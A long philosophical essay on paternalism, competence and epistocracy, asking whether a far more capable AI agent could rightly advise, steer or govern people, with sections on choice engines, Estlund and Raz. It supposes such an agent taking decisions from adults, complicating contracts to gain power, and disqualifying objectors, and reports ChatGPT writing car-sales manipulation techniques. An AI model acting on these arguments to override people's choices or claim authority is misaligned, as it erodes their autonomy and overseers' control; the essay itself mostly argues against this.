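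It could also correct for impatience. In one study that Sunstein cites, car buyers were willing to pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car that would save them a dollar in fuel, with future savings discounted at 4%. An engine could show such a buyer that paying $800 more now would save $8,000 over ten years. Sunstein admits that the evidence is mixed, since other studies find that buyers do consider fuel costs closely. He says that planners must demonstrate a bias before correcting it.

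This largely answers Rizzo and Whitman's objection about differences between people. They assumed that a planner must impose one policy on everybody, but a personal adviser need not. An adviser who could see someone's spending or diet could also see how they compensate elsewhere, and could ask about the rule that allows desserts at weekends. But the adviser could not learn from more data whether smoking or resolving to quit reflects what a smoker really wants.

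Whether a choice engine is paternalistic depends on who asked for it and what it does. Sunstein considers even a satellite navigation device mildly paternalistic, because it is supposed to know the way better than the driver. Sugden replies that if all hired expertise is paternalistic, including a car mechanic's, the word loses any useful meaning. Sugden is right if paternalism requires a lack of consent, since a driver who asks for directions has consented to them. That argument does not apply when an employer or a law requires people to choose through an engine. Sunstein suggests that a moderately paternalistic engine might show an "are you sure?" prompt and require several clicks before a worker can choose a pension plan with high fees, while a highly paternalistic one might forbid every plan except the one it rates best for that worker.

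Sunstein names several dangers:

- An engine may be coarse, relying on a few facts such as age and income and giving everyone much the same answer.
- It may have biases of its own. Language models show some human biases, and may have others that nobody has yet identified.
- Its designers may be self-interested or malevolent. An engine that knows a person's weaknesses can exploit them as easily as correct them. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it produced a list of ten techniques, with a note on ethics at each end.

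He wants the law to respond, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are worse than another option in every respect. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) restates the case in terms of Mill and Hayek. He argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity while helping people overcome ignorance and bias, and adds that "illiberal or antiliberal AI" already exists.

Sunstein imagines a "Keep It Simple" engine, which offers a few options, and a "Tell Me Everything" engine. People could pick between them, or the AI could assign each person the one it predicts they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. In the second case, that prediction would determine how much information the actual person sees, and so how well they can check the AI's next prediction.

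### Predicting what a person would choose

When patients are unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that these stand-ins predicted the patient's treatment preference correctly only 68% of the time, even though they were often the people who knew the patient best. This is a problem for planners, who know people much less well, but it also leaves plenty of room for a machine to do better.

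In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records so that its predictions would reflect how the patient differs from similar people.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) gives some idea of what such a model could do. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to a long-running social survey and got about 69% right. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers. The researchers describe the model as 85% as accurate as the participants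 themselves, because 69 is about 85% of 81.

AI models have improved greatly since then, so they can probably do better than 69%. The 81% means that people changed about one answer in five within a fortnight, even though little may have happened to them in between. Some of those changes were surely careless answers, but others support Sugden's suspicion that on many questions people have no settled preference for a predictor to find.

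Predicting what someone will choose is different from knowing what is good for them. A perfect model of Ted's habits would predict that he will buy cigarettes tomorrow. Helping him requires predicting a choice he has never managed to make, such as quitting, and there are no past choices to check that prediction against.

### The danger that choice engines work

In a reply to "Liberal AI", the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that "the Choice Engine's greatest danger is that it works". The institute, which trains people to build AI, thinks Sunstein uses only half of Mill's argument. Mill held that people know their own interests, but also that judgement, like a muscle, grows through use. People who merely follow custom, he thought, get no practice in working out what they want. Someone who lets an engine choose her car may get a better car, but she has not weighed price against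 comfort or asked herself what she cares about.

The institute says that deferring to the engine once does no harm, but that doing so for years might. The better the engine's advice, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice people get at deliberating. Eventually they want what the engine recommends, partly because its earlier recommendations shaped their wants. They are free to opt out but no longer have the judgement to know when they should. They would also be easy to exploit if somebody began to run the engine for profit. The institute expects people who never had much practice at deliberating to lose the most.

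As evidence, it cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT did 48% better on math practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Skill at math exams may be a poor guide to whether people can judge what matters in their own lives. People who can no longer read a map because they use satellite navigation are not obviously less free. The worry is more serious for decisions about careers or medical treatment, where part of the task is working out what one wants.

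A defender of Sunstein could add that the objection is itself paternalistic. Withholding a good adviser from people so that they will exercise their judgement resembles refusing to help a friend build shelves because it would do him good to learn carpentry. Adults may decide not to practise choosing refrigerators. The Cosmos argument is a good reason for people to be careful about what they delegate and for schools to teach deliberation, but it is a weaker reason to stop an informed adult from delegating.

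In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that growing complexity may overwhelm people without AI, while AI that frames their choices threatens their autonomy on a scale no human nudger could match. He proposes that AI should imitate Socrates, asking questions that help people examine their own views instead of steering them to an answer, so that they get help and still practice using their own judgment. If someone wanted help choosing a car, such a system might ask what they disliked about their last one, and whether that still matters now that their children have left home.

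Bastani's experiment gives this idea some support. It also tested a version of the AI that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of answers. Students who used this version improved even more in practice, and the harm to their exam results largely disappeared. But questions can also steer people. A system that asks Ann about her grandchildren every time she mentions cigarettes is nudging her, and its choice of question is a form of choice architecture, just like the order of food in a cafeteria. Questions also take time, which a person with a simple need may resent.

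### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have had to take a position on these questions because their models already advise people about health, money and work. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should care about both the user's wellbeing and the user's right to decide. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, forbids the models to pursue their own agenda by steering users. The models may express concern about a user's choice but should respect the final decision.

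Both documents are close to Mill's view of advice, but they leave the model to judge where concern for a user's wellbeing becomes steering them. Anthropic's constitution, for example, accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. This is sensible, but the model again has to guess the views of an idealised self.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

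The argument from knowledge depends on who is likely to be right about a person's good, so a sufficiently well-informed adviser would answer most of it. Such an adviser could replace Mill's general presumptions with facts about the individual, and could gather much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could collect. There would still be doubts about the adviser's motives, about lost opportunities for discovery, and about people who have no settled preference for the adviser to be right about.

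The argument from a right to decide does not depend on who is likely to judge correctly. Suppose a hospital has a program that predicts patients' choices correctly 99 times in 100. If a patient is unconscious, the doctors have good reason to follow its prediction. If she is awake, they must ask her. They would have to ask even if the program were never wrong, because her answer gives or refuses permission and a prediction can't.

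The same holds if the machine knows what would be best for her, not just what she would choose. The court that upheld Miss B's refusal of ventilation had to find that she was capable of deciding, not that death was better for her than life. Doctors who knew far more about her future than she did could have told her more, but they would still have needed her consent.

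## Whether a gap in ability makes adults like children

Miss B could refuse a ventilator, but no judge would let a four-year-old do so. Parents and doctors decide for small children, and almost everyone thinks they should. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin describes Mill as placing the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism when the person is a child, and on those who want to interfere when the person is an adult of sound mind.

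If an agent's understanding exceeded an adult's by as much as the adult's exceeds a four-year-old's, would the adult be in the child's position? *Epistocratic Paternalism* argues that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone. Taking charge is plausibly justified, though, if that person's competence is low enough and the other agent would do sufficiently better. A far abler agent would clearly meet the second condition, but whether the adult meets the first depends on where the threshold for competence lies.

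### Comparative and threshold competence

The philosopher Daniel Wikler took up this question in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses a term that many people now find offensive. He wrote about people with mild intellectual disabilities. The law often restricted their rights, such as the right to sign contracts, for their own protection. If the majority may restrict them because it is more intelligent, then gifted people may restrict the majority for the same reason. Most people accept the first restriction and would be outraged by the second, so they need a principle that permits only the first.

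On the comparative view, competence depends on how far one person's ability exceeds another's. This view cannot supply the principle, because it treats the gap between the gifted and the average person the same way as the gap between the average person and someone less able. On the threshold view, competence is the ability to do a particular task well enough. Someone who can work out roughly whether they can afford a loan is competent to borrow, even if an actuary could work it out to the penny. The gifted therefore have no claim to authority over the majority, who can already manage the task.

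Suppose ability could be measured in points, and Ana has 40, Ben has 100 and Cleo has 160. On the comparative view, a lead of 60 points entitles one person to restrict another.

| | Who may restrict them on the comparative view? | May they decide if the task takes 70 points? | If it takes 150? | If it takes 35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana (40)** | Ben and Cleo | No | No | Yes |
| **Ben (100)** | Cleo | Yes | No | Yes |
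| **Cleo (160)** | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If an agent with 1,000 points arrives, the comparative view lets it restrict all three of them. The threshold view gives it no new power over anyone, as long as the tasks stay the same.

*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh 2015) lists the abilities that most writers think a decision requires: telling the options apart, understanding their main consequences, taking rough account of how likely these are, evaluating them by one's own values, and acting on the result. The degree to which a person has each ability is a question of fact, but deciding how much is enough to let the decision stand takes a moral judgement.

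Den Hartogh would therefore give up the threshold. He would weigh a person's abilities together with the harm the decision would do, its importance to their own values, and the infringement of autonomy in overruling it. This accurately describes what many doctors do, but it offers less protection against a far abler agent. Such an agent would foresee harm in many choices that look safe to everyone else, so it would find more reasons to interfere as its foresight improved, whereas a threshold would still protect anyone who met it.

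### Who decides how hard life is

The last two columns of the table show the problem Wikler found with the threshold view. Ben loses his right to decide if the task becomes harder, and Ana gains hers if it becomes easier, although neither of them has changed. Much of the difficulty of adult life comes from decisions a society has made about its contracts, taxes and forms. Under the threshold view, Ana falls short of what the task requires, but the view does not explain why the task must require so much.

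Wikler returned to the point in a later chapter, which *Future Incompetence* quotes at length. He writes that people with intellectual disabilities may not seem slow to themselves on certain farms, but become slow as soon as they move to the city. The majority arranges society to suit itself, and society's less able members "become incompetent". A humane government then restricts their rights to protect them from surroundings that have become dangerous.

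Wikler next imagines that some people, but not all, have their intelligence artificially enhanced. He asks whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humane intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes." He wonders whether ordinary people would have any better complaint than that they, rather than others, would now be the ones restricted.

The "yes" follows only if the enhanced may make society as difficult as they like. Wikler's comparison does show that ordinary people cannot deny them this freedom while claiming it for themselves. But ordinary people could give up the claim and accept that the able owe the less able a society the less able can manage, at least where the burden is small. If a town builds a library at the top of a flight of stairs, it has a duty to people in wheelchairs, and sending someone to choose their books does not fulfil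 it.

Anthropologists and sociologists give some support to the idea that competence depends on surroundings. *Questions of Competence*, a collection of their essays on places including the United States, Greenland, Uganda and Belize, describes intellectual disability as socially constructed and varying from one culture to another. But someone who cannot count will struggle with money wherever people use it, and no society can make fire or deep water safe.

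### A world that only an abler mind can follow

Suppose that the terms of Ben's pension plan come to depend on thousands of linked prices and change every hour. A far abler mind can tell a sound plan from a ruinous one at a glance, but Ben can't even after weeks of study. Landlords, insurers and hospitals write their terms the same way, and he can lose his home by signing carelessly. He no longer understands the main consequences of his options, so by den Hartogh's list he is not competent to choose between them. Under the threshold view, he was protected from Cleo, but he is now in the same position as Ana.

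In *The Child in the Moral Order*, the philosopher Schrag (1977) wrote that the growing complexity of civilisation lets us imagine a future in which most adults are like our own children. He pointed out that this had already happened in one area, since no adult may buy powerful drugs without a doctor's authorisation.

One response is to raise the threshold for competence as tasks get harder, and take the harder decisions away from people who can no longer understand them. They could still make the easier ones. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can leave people more freedom while still giving them the protection they need. Prescription rules work similarly, and most people are comfortable with them. In Ben's world, however, the same reasoning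 covers his home, his savings and his medical care, and enough limited restrictions would leave him with about as much freedom as a child. If the abler agents also write the contracts, they can gain power over him by making the contracts harder to understand.

They could not justify that power by Ben's consent, either. Den Hartogh discusses Mark Wicclair's argument that someone who is not competent to refuse a treatment is not competent to accept it. Den Hartogh agrees to the extent that such a person lacks the authority to make that choice, whichever way they would make it. An agent that declares Ben unfit to reject its guardianship therefore cannot treat his signature as consent.

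Simplifying the tasks would leave Ben in charge. The law could require every pension provider to offer a plan with fixed charges that an ordinary person can understand in an hour. The complicated hourly plan might earn more, so Ben and Cleo might both lose money if the simple plan replaced it. If the simple plan were only an addition, Cleo could still buy the complicated one. Decisions about drugs are harder to simplify, because nobody designed the human body and simpler paperwork will not make a drug's effects on it easier to predict.

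For tasks that nobody can simplify, Ben could ask the far abler mind for help. It could read the contract, tell him that he would probably lose his home if he fell ill, and let him decide whether to sign. He can understand that risk without understanding every clause. English law already expects something like this. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help them make it have failed.

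Help on request is the best of these responses because it counts what Ben can do with an adviser as part of his ability to decide, but it leaves him dependent on the adviser's summary. Den Hartogh remarks that if his doctor warned him about earth rays, he would ignore the advice and might stop trusting the doctor. Ben may be unable to catch his adviser's errors this way if its good advice sounds just as strange to him. A second adviser with different interests would help, but Ben would still be choosing among descriptions he could not verify. He would have the most reason to want simpler contracts when the stakes were highest.

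### What is special about childhood

The comparison with children assumes that paternalism towards them is justified because they lack ability. Schrag tests this with an invented explorer's report on a people called the Namuh, among whom the strong and knowledgeable Tluda rule the weak and ignorant Dlihc. The Tluda protect and feed the Dlihc, but also choose their religion, decide where they may enjoy themselves, and punish them on flimsy evidence. The Tluda say that they act from love and will one day emancipate the Dlihc. The names are "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards, so readers who condemn the Tluda are condemning how adults treat children in their own society.

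Schrag then looks for a difference in ability that would justify a firm line between adults and children at about 21, the traditional age of majority. Speech and movement develop far too early. Puberty comes closer to the right age but isn't clearly relevant to whether people can run their own lives. Rationality in the everyday sense is relevant, but it grows so gradually that some older people may be as far ahead of a 21-year-old as the 21-year-old is of a 12-year-old. A stricter definition, such as mastery of the logical operations that the psychologist Jean Piaget tested, would exclude many adults, and some people who meet it still manage their affairs badly.

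Hall (2011), in *Origins and Departures*, reviews psychological studies suggesting that most people make decisions much as adults do by the age of 14 or 15. A standard of ability strict enough to exclude teenagers would therefore also exclude many adults. Hall quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who suspected that the argument for governing children also applied to "the majority of mankind". Hall concludes that if ability is the basis of adults' equal freedom, the threshold must be low.

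A low threshold is good for adults facing a more capable agent, since most of them clear it easily. But it doesn't explain parents' authority over teenagers, which Hall doesn't think parents should give up. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, argues that stage of life matters even between two people with the same general psychological attributes. Hall's version is that being made to study at fifteen does not disrupt a person's life plans the way it would in middle age. On this account, a forty-year-old is not in a child's position towards any agent, however capable. Children also grow up, whereas Ben might never catch up with the agent that governed him.

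Stage of life can't be the whole explanation. A parent pulls a toddler out of the road because the toddler does not understand cars. If Ben were about to step into a danger that only the far abler agent could see, it could pull him back for the same reason. Anyone who would seize the man on Mill's unsafe bridge should accept that. But the man on the bridge would thank his rescuer once he heard the reason. Den Hartogh contrasts him with a patient with dementia whose carers will not let her cook. They may be able to justify this, though not to her. If the abler agent's reasons were beyond Ben's understanding, he would be in her position, and the agent could not show him that it was not simply taking over.

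Schrag defends a firm boundary between adults and children, though he would consider drawing it at 14 or 15. He accepts that a gradual scale fits the facts about human development better, but he worries that people who believed in the scale would have less defence against paternalism. He admits that his position may look like a "noble lie", except that everyone would believe it for their own good. He also thinks that most adults judge their own interests better than anyone else would, and that rule by substitute parents without a parent's natural sympathy would almost certainly turn into exploitation. A far more capable agent might prove him wrong about who judges best, but its ability would not be evidence that it had that sympathy.

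### Declining to look

The political philosopher Ian Carter offers a reason to ignore differences in ability without pretending they are absent. It relies on what philosophers call a range property, an all-or-nothing feature that things can share equally despite their underlying differences. Every point inside a circle, for example, is equally inside it, although some are nearer the centre. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, argues that societies do, and should, base people's equal status on a range property and not directly on the varying abilities beneath it. Once a person clears the threshold, others treat them as opaque and decline to measure how capable they are, an attitude Carter calls opacity respect. An election official who knows that one voter is a physicist and another failed every exam still counts one vote for each.

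Without limits, this duty of opacity would forbid employers to interview applicants. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, answers that objection with two possible readings of the duty. On the first, it applies only between the state and its citizens. On the second, it also applies between individuals, but they need only disregard the basic capacities that make someone an agent at all, while the state must also disregard certain other abilities. An employer could then test an applicant's bookkeeping without judging their fitness to run their own life. A far more capable agent that governed people would have duties of opacity on either reading.

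Opacity respect could bind even an agent that sees human minds in detail because, as the example of the election official shows, it does not depend on ignorance. It requires leaving certain knowledge out of one's reasons for treating people as one does, and an agent can do that even with knowledge it cannot help having. Bennett's *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect* uses Carter's idea to argue that the state disrespects offenders when it forces interventions on their brains. An agent able to trace Ben's poor decisions to their causes might be tempted to correct those causes directly, and the same objection would apply.

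How such an agent would apply the threshold is harder to say. People mostly presume that an adult is competent and investigate only when they have reason for doubt. Den Hartogh thinks people can treat one another as moral equals only on that basis. An agent that noticed every lapse of attention and every bad inference would always have reason for doubt. It would need a rule about which lapses count, and it could not simply use its own standards, because every human being would fail them.

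The agent could also ask why it should respect a threshold that must seem very low to it. Carter's circle explains why differences above the threshold should not affect status, but not why the threshold is where it is. The best answer is that people who meet it can form a view of how to live, act on it, and answer to others for what they do. They can still do these things even if another mind does them far better. Opacity respect can therefore give a far more capable agent a duty, but it does not give people a way to enforce that duty.

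Opacity respect would not stop the agent from helping, either. A patient who asks a doctor to find out why she keeps forgetting her pills has invited the doctor to look. Ben can invite his adviser to look too, as long as it doesn't later use what it learned as grounds for taking the decision away from him.

### Mill's "barbarians"

Mill based his exception for "backward" societies on the same comparison, likening their members, whom he called "barbarians", to children who have not yet come of age. He accepted despotism over them if it improved them. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, so he had helped to administer the form of rule he described.

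His critic James Fitzjames Stephen, who had served in the government of India, extended the reasoning behind the exception to England. If the Mughal emperor Akbar could coerce Hindu nobles for their own good, he asked in 1873, why could educated Englishmen not coerce ignorant ones? Schrag says Stephen was the only philosopher he had found who clearly saw how much depended on the line between adults and children. Stephen meant his question as an argument for coercion at home, but it works at least as well as an argument against the exception abroad.

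Mill's exception classed people by nation. Hall points out that liberals would never accept race, sex or class as a rough stand-in for ability when somebody's liberty was at stake, yet the exception denied self-government to Indian judges and scholars along with everyone else. It also let the colonial power decide when its subjects had improved enough. Britain chose recruits for the Indian Civil Service by competitive examination from 1855, but held the examination only in London until 1922.

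Mill knew how unreliable such judgements were when they were made about women. In *The Subjection of Women*, which Hall quotes, he denied that anyone could know the nature of the two sexes while they had only been seen in their present relation to each other. He wrote that what people called women's nature was "an eminently artificial thing". The same problem arises in judging a people under foreign rule, who get little chance to show that they can govern themselves.

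Colonial governments were wrong about the gap in ability between themselves and the people they ruled, though they were confident and many of their officials were sincere. A much more capable agent might be right about such a gap, but people who cannot check its measurements cannot tell whether it is repeating the error. An agent should therefore not be the one to judge people incompetent if that judgment would give it power over them.

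## Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

A ruler could accept that adults are able to run their own lives and elect a government, and claim only that it would do both better. Would being better at both give it legitimate authority, which is a right to give directives that others have a duty to follow? The power to force people to comply is not enough for legitimate authority, since people do nothing wrong by running away from a gunman.

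### The argument for epistocracy

Philosophers call rule by those who know more "epistocracy". Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, credits the word to David Estlund, a philosopher who opposes the idea. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know the better answers more reliably than others do.
3. Those who know better should rule.

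Plato gave the classic version in the *Republic*, where he compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and deny that steering takes any skill. He wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training. According to *Plato against Democracy*, his basic idea is that a regime is defective if it gives people a right to share in office whether or not they have shown any qualification for it. Mill would have given most adults one vote and the educated more than one. According to Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the contemporary philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and argues that the law should not let uninformed and irrational people vote at all.

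The first two premises are hard to deny. Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already accepts that at least one political claim is true, which counts against the view that political opinions are only personal preferences. He adds that we all think some people's political judgement is much worse than others'. Viehoff thinks that without these two premises it is hard to make sense of how people criticise politicians or choose between candidates. Most of the debate is therefore about the third premise, and about whether anyone could safely act on it.

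### Dahl's objections to guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship". He took the idea seriously, partly because controlling nuclear weapons seemed too complex for the public. In an essay drawn from his book on the subject, Dahl says guardians would need to know what the public good is, know how to achieve it, and have the virtue to pursue it.

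He devoted a chapter of *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) to attacking guardianship. Three of his objections bear on a ruler that is more capable than any person:

- Nobody has shown that they have the moral knowledge. A weapons engineer may know exactly what a missile can do, but that does not tell her how great a risk of war a country should run to deter an invasion. This objection depends only partly on human limits. A far abler agent could master every technical speciality at once, but it could demonstrate moral knowledge only if moral questions allow for demonstration.
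- An elite that the people do not control may not act on what it knows. This depends on a failing of character that human rulers have often shown. An agent without that failing would escape the objection, but being clever does not make an agent good.
- Nobody except the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite. This does not depend on any failing in the guardians. Even perfect ones would need somebody to recognise them.

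Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's objections, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. Shaveko therefore doubts that universal suffrage is morally justified. This argument defends the second premise well but does less to answer the objection about recognition, because someone still has to identify the people with these virtues and skills.

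Dahl thought that citizens could delegate a great deal to experts, as a patient does to a surgeon, provided they kept the final say. An epistocrat wants them to give up the final say as well.

### Estlund's expert/boss fallacy

Estlund admits that Plato's side has an apt comparison with medicine, since it would be stupid to put the treatment to a vote when a patient's life is in danger. But he thinks that deriving authority from expertise alone is a mistake, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise. Most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so an epistocrat has only expertise to base authority on.

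In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, Estlund uses religion as his example. If whoever knows best may rule, then whether Catholics may govern everyone else depends only on whether Catholic doctrine is true. If the Catholics were powerful enough, they could settle that question themselves. Estlund thinks this is plainly the wrong way to decide who governs, and that replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument.

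He thinks the argument overlooks people who do not accept that the expert is an expert. He holds that a justification of political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Many mistaken views qualify, though crazy and vicious ones do not, so a Nazi's objection to equal rights has no weight. Even if an atheist is wrong about God, Catholics may not coerce her on grounds that only Catholics accept.

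Estlund conjectures that no group's claim to know better than the rest could pass this test. Even if well-educated people know more economics, they may share some bias that damages their moral judgement. Caplan's research had controlled for race, class, sex and religion, but Estlund answers that a reasonable citizen could still suspect a bias that nobody has yet thought of, since such biases have often come to light before.

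Estlund rejects rule by experts, so he has to explain why anyone should obey a majority that may know less. Fairness can't be the whole reason, since tossing a coin would be just as fair and cost less. He compares democracy with trial by jury. A jailer must not free a convict he privately believes is innocent, and a vigilante must not punish someone the jury has acquitted. Verdicts bind people even when they are mistaken, but only because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. Democratic laws similarly bind people because elections and public debate do better than chance, and better than any other method acceptable to all qualified points of view. Other methods may be more accurate, but they aren't acceptable to all of those points of view.

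Estlund's objection depends on reasonable doubt about who the experts are, so it would no longer apply if only the crazy or vicious doubted that an agent knew best. Another part of his theory might even support the agent's rule. He thinks a government can have authority over people who never consented to it, if it would have been morally wrong for them to refuse consent. He uses this idea to defend democracy, but a supporter of the agent could say it would be wrong to refuse a ruler that everyone sensible expects to prevent wars and famines.

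But people can agree about an agent's ability without agreeing that it is right about everything. A Catholic and an atheist might both accept that it forecasts harvests better than any ministry without having to accept its view of abortion. Political decisions usually involve moral questions as well as factual ones. To meet Estlund's requirement, the agent's judgment would need to be beyond reasonable doubt on both.

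### Two replies to Estlund

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund does not consider every plausible form of epistocracy, and that his argument does not rule them all out. Other critics, whom Viehoff cites, doubt that there is a principled way to separate qualified points of view from the rest. That doubt matters when one party is far more capable than the others, because if the abler agent drew the line, it could disqualify everyone who objected to its rule.

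Lippert-Rasmussen has a simpler reason to reject the third premise, which is that the options open to a government may depend on who is governing. Suppose an elected government can choose among policies worth up to 100 points to the public, and picks one worth 80. A council of experts would always pick the best policy available to it, but people resent the council and evade its rules, so the best policy it can carry out is worth only 70. The public is then better off under the elected government, even though the council is better at choosing policies.

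That argument shows that expertise does not always justify power, but it does not always rule out a much more capable ruler. An agent that could invent new policies might have options worth 200 points, even after allowing for resentment. Lippert-Rasmussen himself calls the argument modest.

In reply to Estlund, Brennan accepts that a nutritionist may not force anyone to follow a diet, even with proof that it would do them good. But he points out that voters also hold power over other people, since someone who votes in ignorance helps choose who will tax, police and perhaps conscript everyone else. He therefore defends epistocracy with what he calls the anti-authority tenet, which holds that if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that is a good enough reason not to give them political authority over others.

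This is a strong reply, because it applies Estlund's question about experts to incompetent voters. But taking the vote from some people gives those who keep it more power over them. Somebody also has to set the test, and Estlund's worry about hidden biases applies to whoever does.

The tenet's implications for a far more capable agent depend on whether Brennan judges competence against a threshold or by comparison with others. Many citizens could meet a threshold, but on the comparative view only the agent could vote. Either way, the tenet limits only people's power over others. It gives the agent no reason to take over a choice that affects only the chooser, so it offers little support for paternalism.

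### Authority as a service

Raz makes a better case for the abler agent, because his argument starts from what the governed gain. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) describes his theory of legitimate authority as by all accounts the most influential. Its main test is the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out as follows. The normal way to show that someone has authority over another person is to show that the person is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

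The person has these reasons whether or not they recognise them. A parent has a reason to keep medicines away from a toddler even if the parent has never thought of it. Raz's test therefore differs from Sunstein's "as judged by themselves", because what people have reason to do may not be what they think or want. A directive should also be based on those reasons. For example, citizens already have a reason to pay a fair share towards the common good, and a good tax law specifies how much they should pay and when.

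In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz uses the law on medicines as an example. People who follow it avoid danger better than people who judge each drug for themselves, because the experts behind the rules know more and because others follow the rules too. Raz accepts that the law might serve the drug companies instead of the patients. It could then fail Raz's test and have no authority over the patients.

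Authority of this kind varies with the person governed and the subject. The law on medicines may bind an ordinary customer but not a pharmacologist who knows more than the regulator, and the regulator's expertise in medicines gives it no authority over marriage. Raz therefore thinks that even fairly just states claim more authority than they have.

A directive that binds someone is both a reason to comply and an exclusionary reason. Like a judge's order to disregard evidence, it pre-empts some of the person's other reasons instead of being weighed against them. Suppose an arbitrator has heard both sides of a dispute about a fence and ruled that it must move a metre. The ruling already takes account of the old map and the neighbour's testimony. If the losing side could reopen the case whenever the map still looked convincing, going to an arbitrator would have been pointless.

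### Why Nora should obey

A numerical example shows the benefit of pre-emption. Nora has 100 decisions to make and would get 60% of them right on her own. An authority would get 80% right in every kind of decision. Nora can decide everything herself, always obey, or obey except when she feels strongly that she should decide for herself. Suppose she feels this way about 30 decisions and would get half of them right by deciding for herself. Her strong feelings are a poor guide, as they often are when people are angry or tempted.

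| What Nora does | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Decides everything herself | 60 |
| Obeys in 70 cases and decides 30 herself | 56 + 15 = 71 |
| Always obeys | 80 |

In the 30 cases she kept for herself, the authority would have been right 24 times, nine more than she was. More generally, if she decides a share *s* of the cases herself and is right in a proportion *r* of them, her overall score is 0.8(1 − *s*) + *rs*, which is more than 0.8 only if *r* is. So she gains by making exceptions only if she can pick out cases in which she does better than the authority.

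Raz allows for some of these. He says people should override a directive when it is clearly mistaken, and otherwise follow it without reopening the question. If five of the authority's 20 errors are so glaring that Nora always spots them, and she never mistakes a sound directive for a glaring error, she can raise her score to 85. Raz's rule also saves her from reexamining every case to check for exceptions.

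The argument becomes stronger as the gap widens. If the authority were right 99% of the time, it would make hardly any errors for Nora to catch, and her 30 exceptions would result in almost 15 fewer correct decisions, rather than nine fewer. The normal justification thesis does not prevent an agent that is better at everything from having authority over everything.

### Choosing a spouse

Raz adds a second test, the independence condition. An authority is legitimate only in matters where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Where people are expected to choose their own husband or wife, an official can't choose one for Nora, even if the official is right about matches 80% of the time and she is right 60%. In those cultures, people can enter a marriage only by their own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which government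 psychologists could direct a man to better friends than he would find for himself, but it may still be better for him to find his own.

Raz gives several grounds for this condition. Parents let their children make some bad decisions because the children will later have nobody else to rely on. That reason would be weaker for people who always had a reliable adviser. Another ground is that the value of a marriage comes partly from the couple's own choice. An adviser would not weaken this reason, because even a better matchmaker can't supply that choice. Raz also writes that people are not fully themselves if they leave too many of their decisions to agents, automata or superiors.

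His remark about too many decisions is needed because the two tests apply to one matter at a time. A far abler agent might be able to show that Nora would do better to follow it about her savings, her diet, her job and where to live, and each case might pass both tests. But if she followed it in all of them, she would have chosen her marriage and little else in her life. So the number of decisions she has already handed over has to count against handing over another, even when the agent would certainly decide it better.

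Raz concedes that the condition only frames the question of whether being right or deciding for oneself matters more, and that sometimes there may be no answer. Being right clearly matters more for a pharmacy regulation. The answer is not obvious for a career, which is partly a way of earning a living and partly a way of making a life of one's own. People who care more about making a life of their own will let the agent decide less.

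### Giving directives great weight

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, doubts that Nora needs to obey an authority even where Raz says she should. She could treat it as she would a good doctor, giving its view great weight but keeping the right to decide for herself. If this brings her the same benefits as obeying, she would be foolish to surrender her judgement. Himma points to patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' advice against recent research, even though they may nearly always end up taking it.

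Suppose that each of Nora's questions has two possible answers, and that she and the authority make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the authority is right 73% of the time. If she gives its view the weight it deserves, she will follow it in every disagreement and score 80, as she would if she had promised to obey. She may do better. If she knows that she is right about her own family 90% of the time, she will be right in 69% of her disagreements with the authority on that subject, and should keep her own answer.

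Himma is therefore right about people who weigh advice well, and Raz is right about those who don't, such as the Nora who scored 71. Himma accepts that someone who can't judge a doctor's advice may do better simply to follow it.

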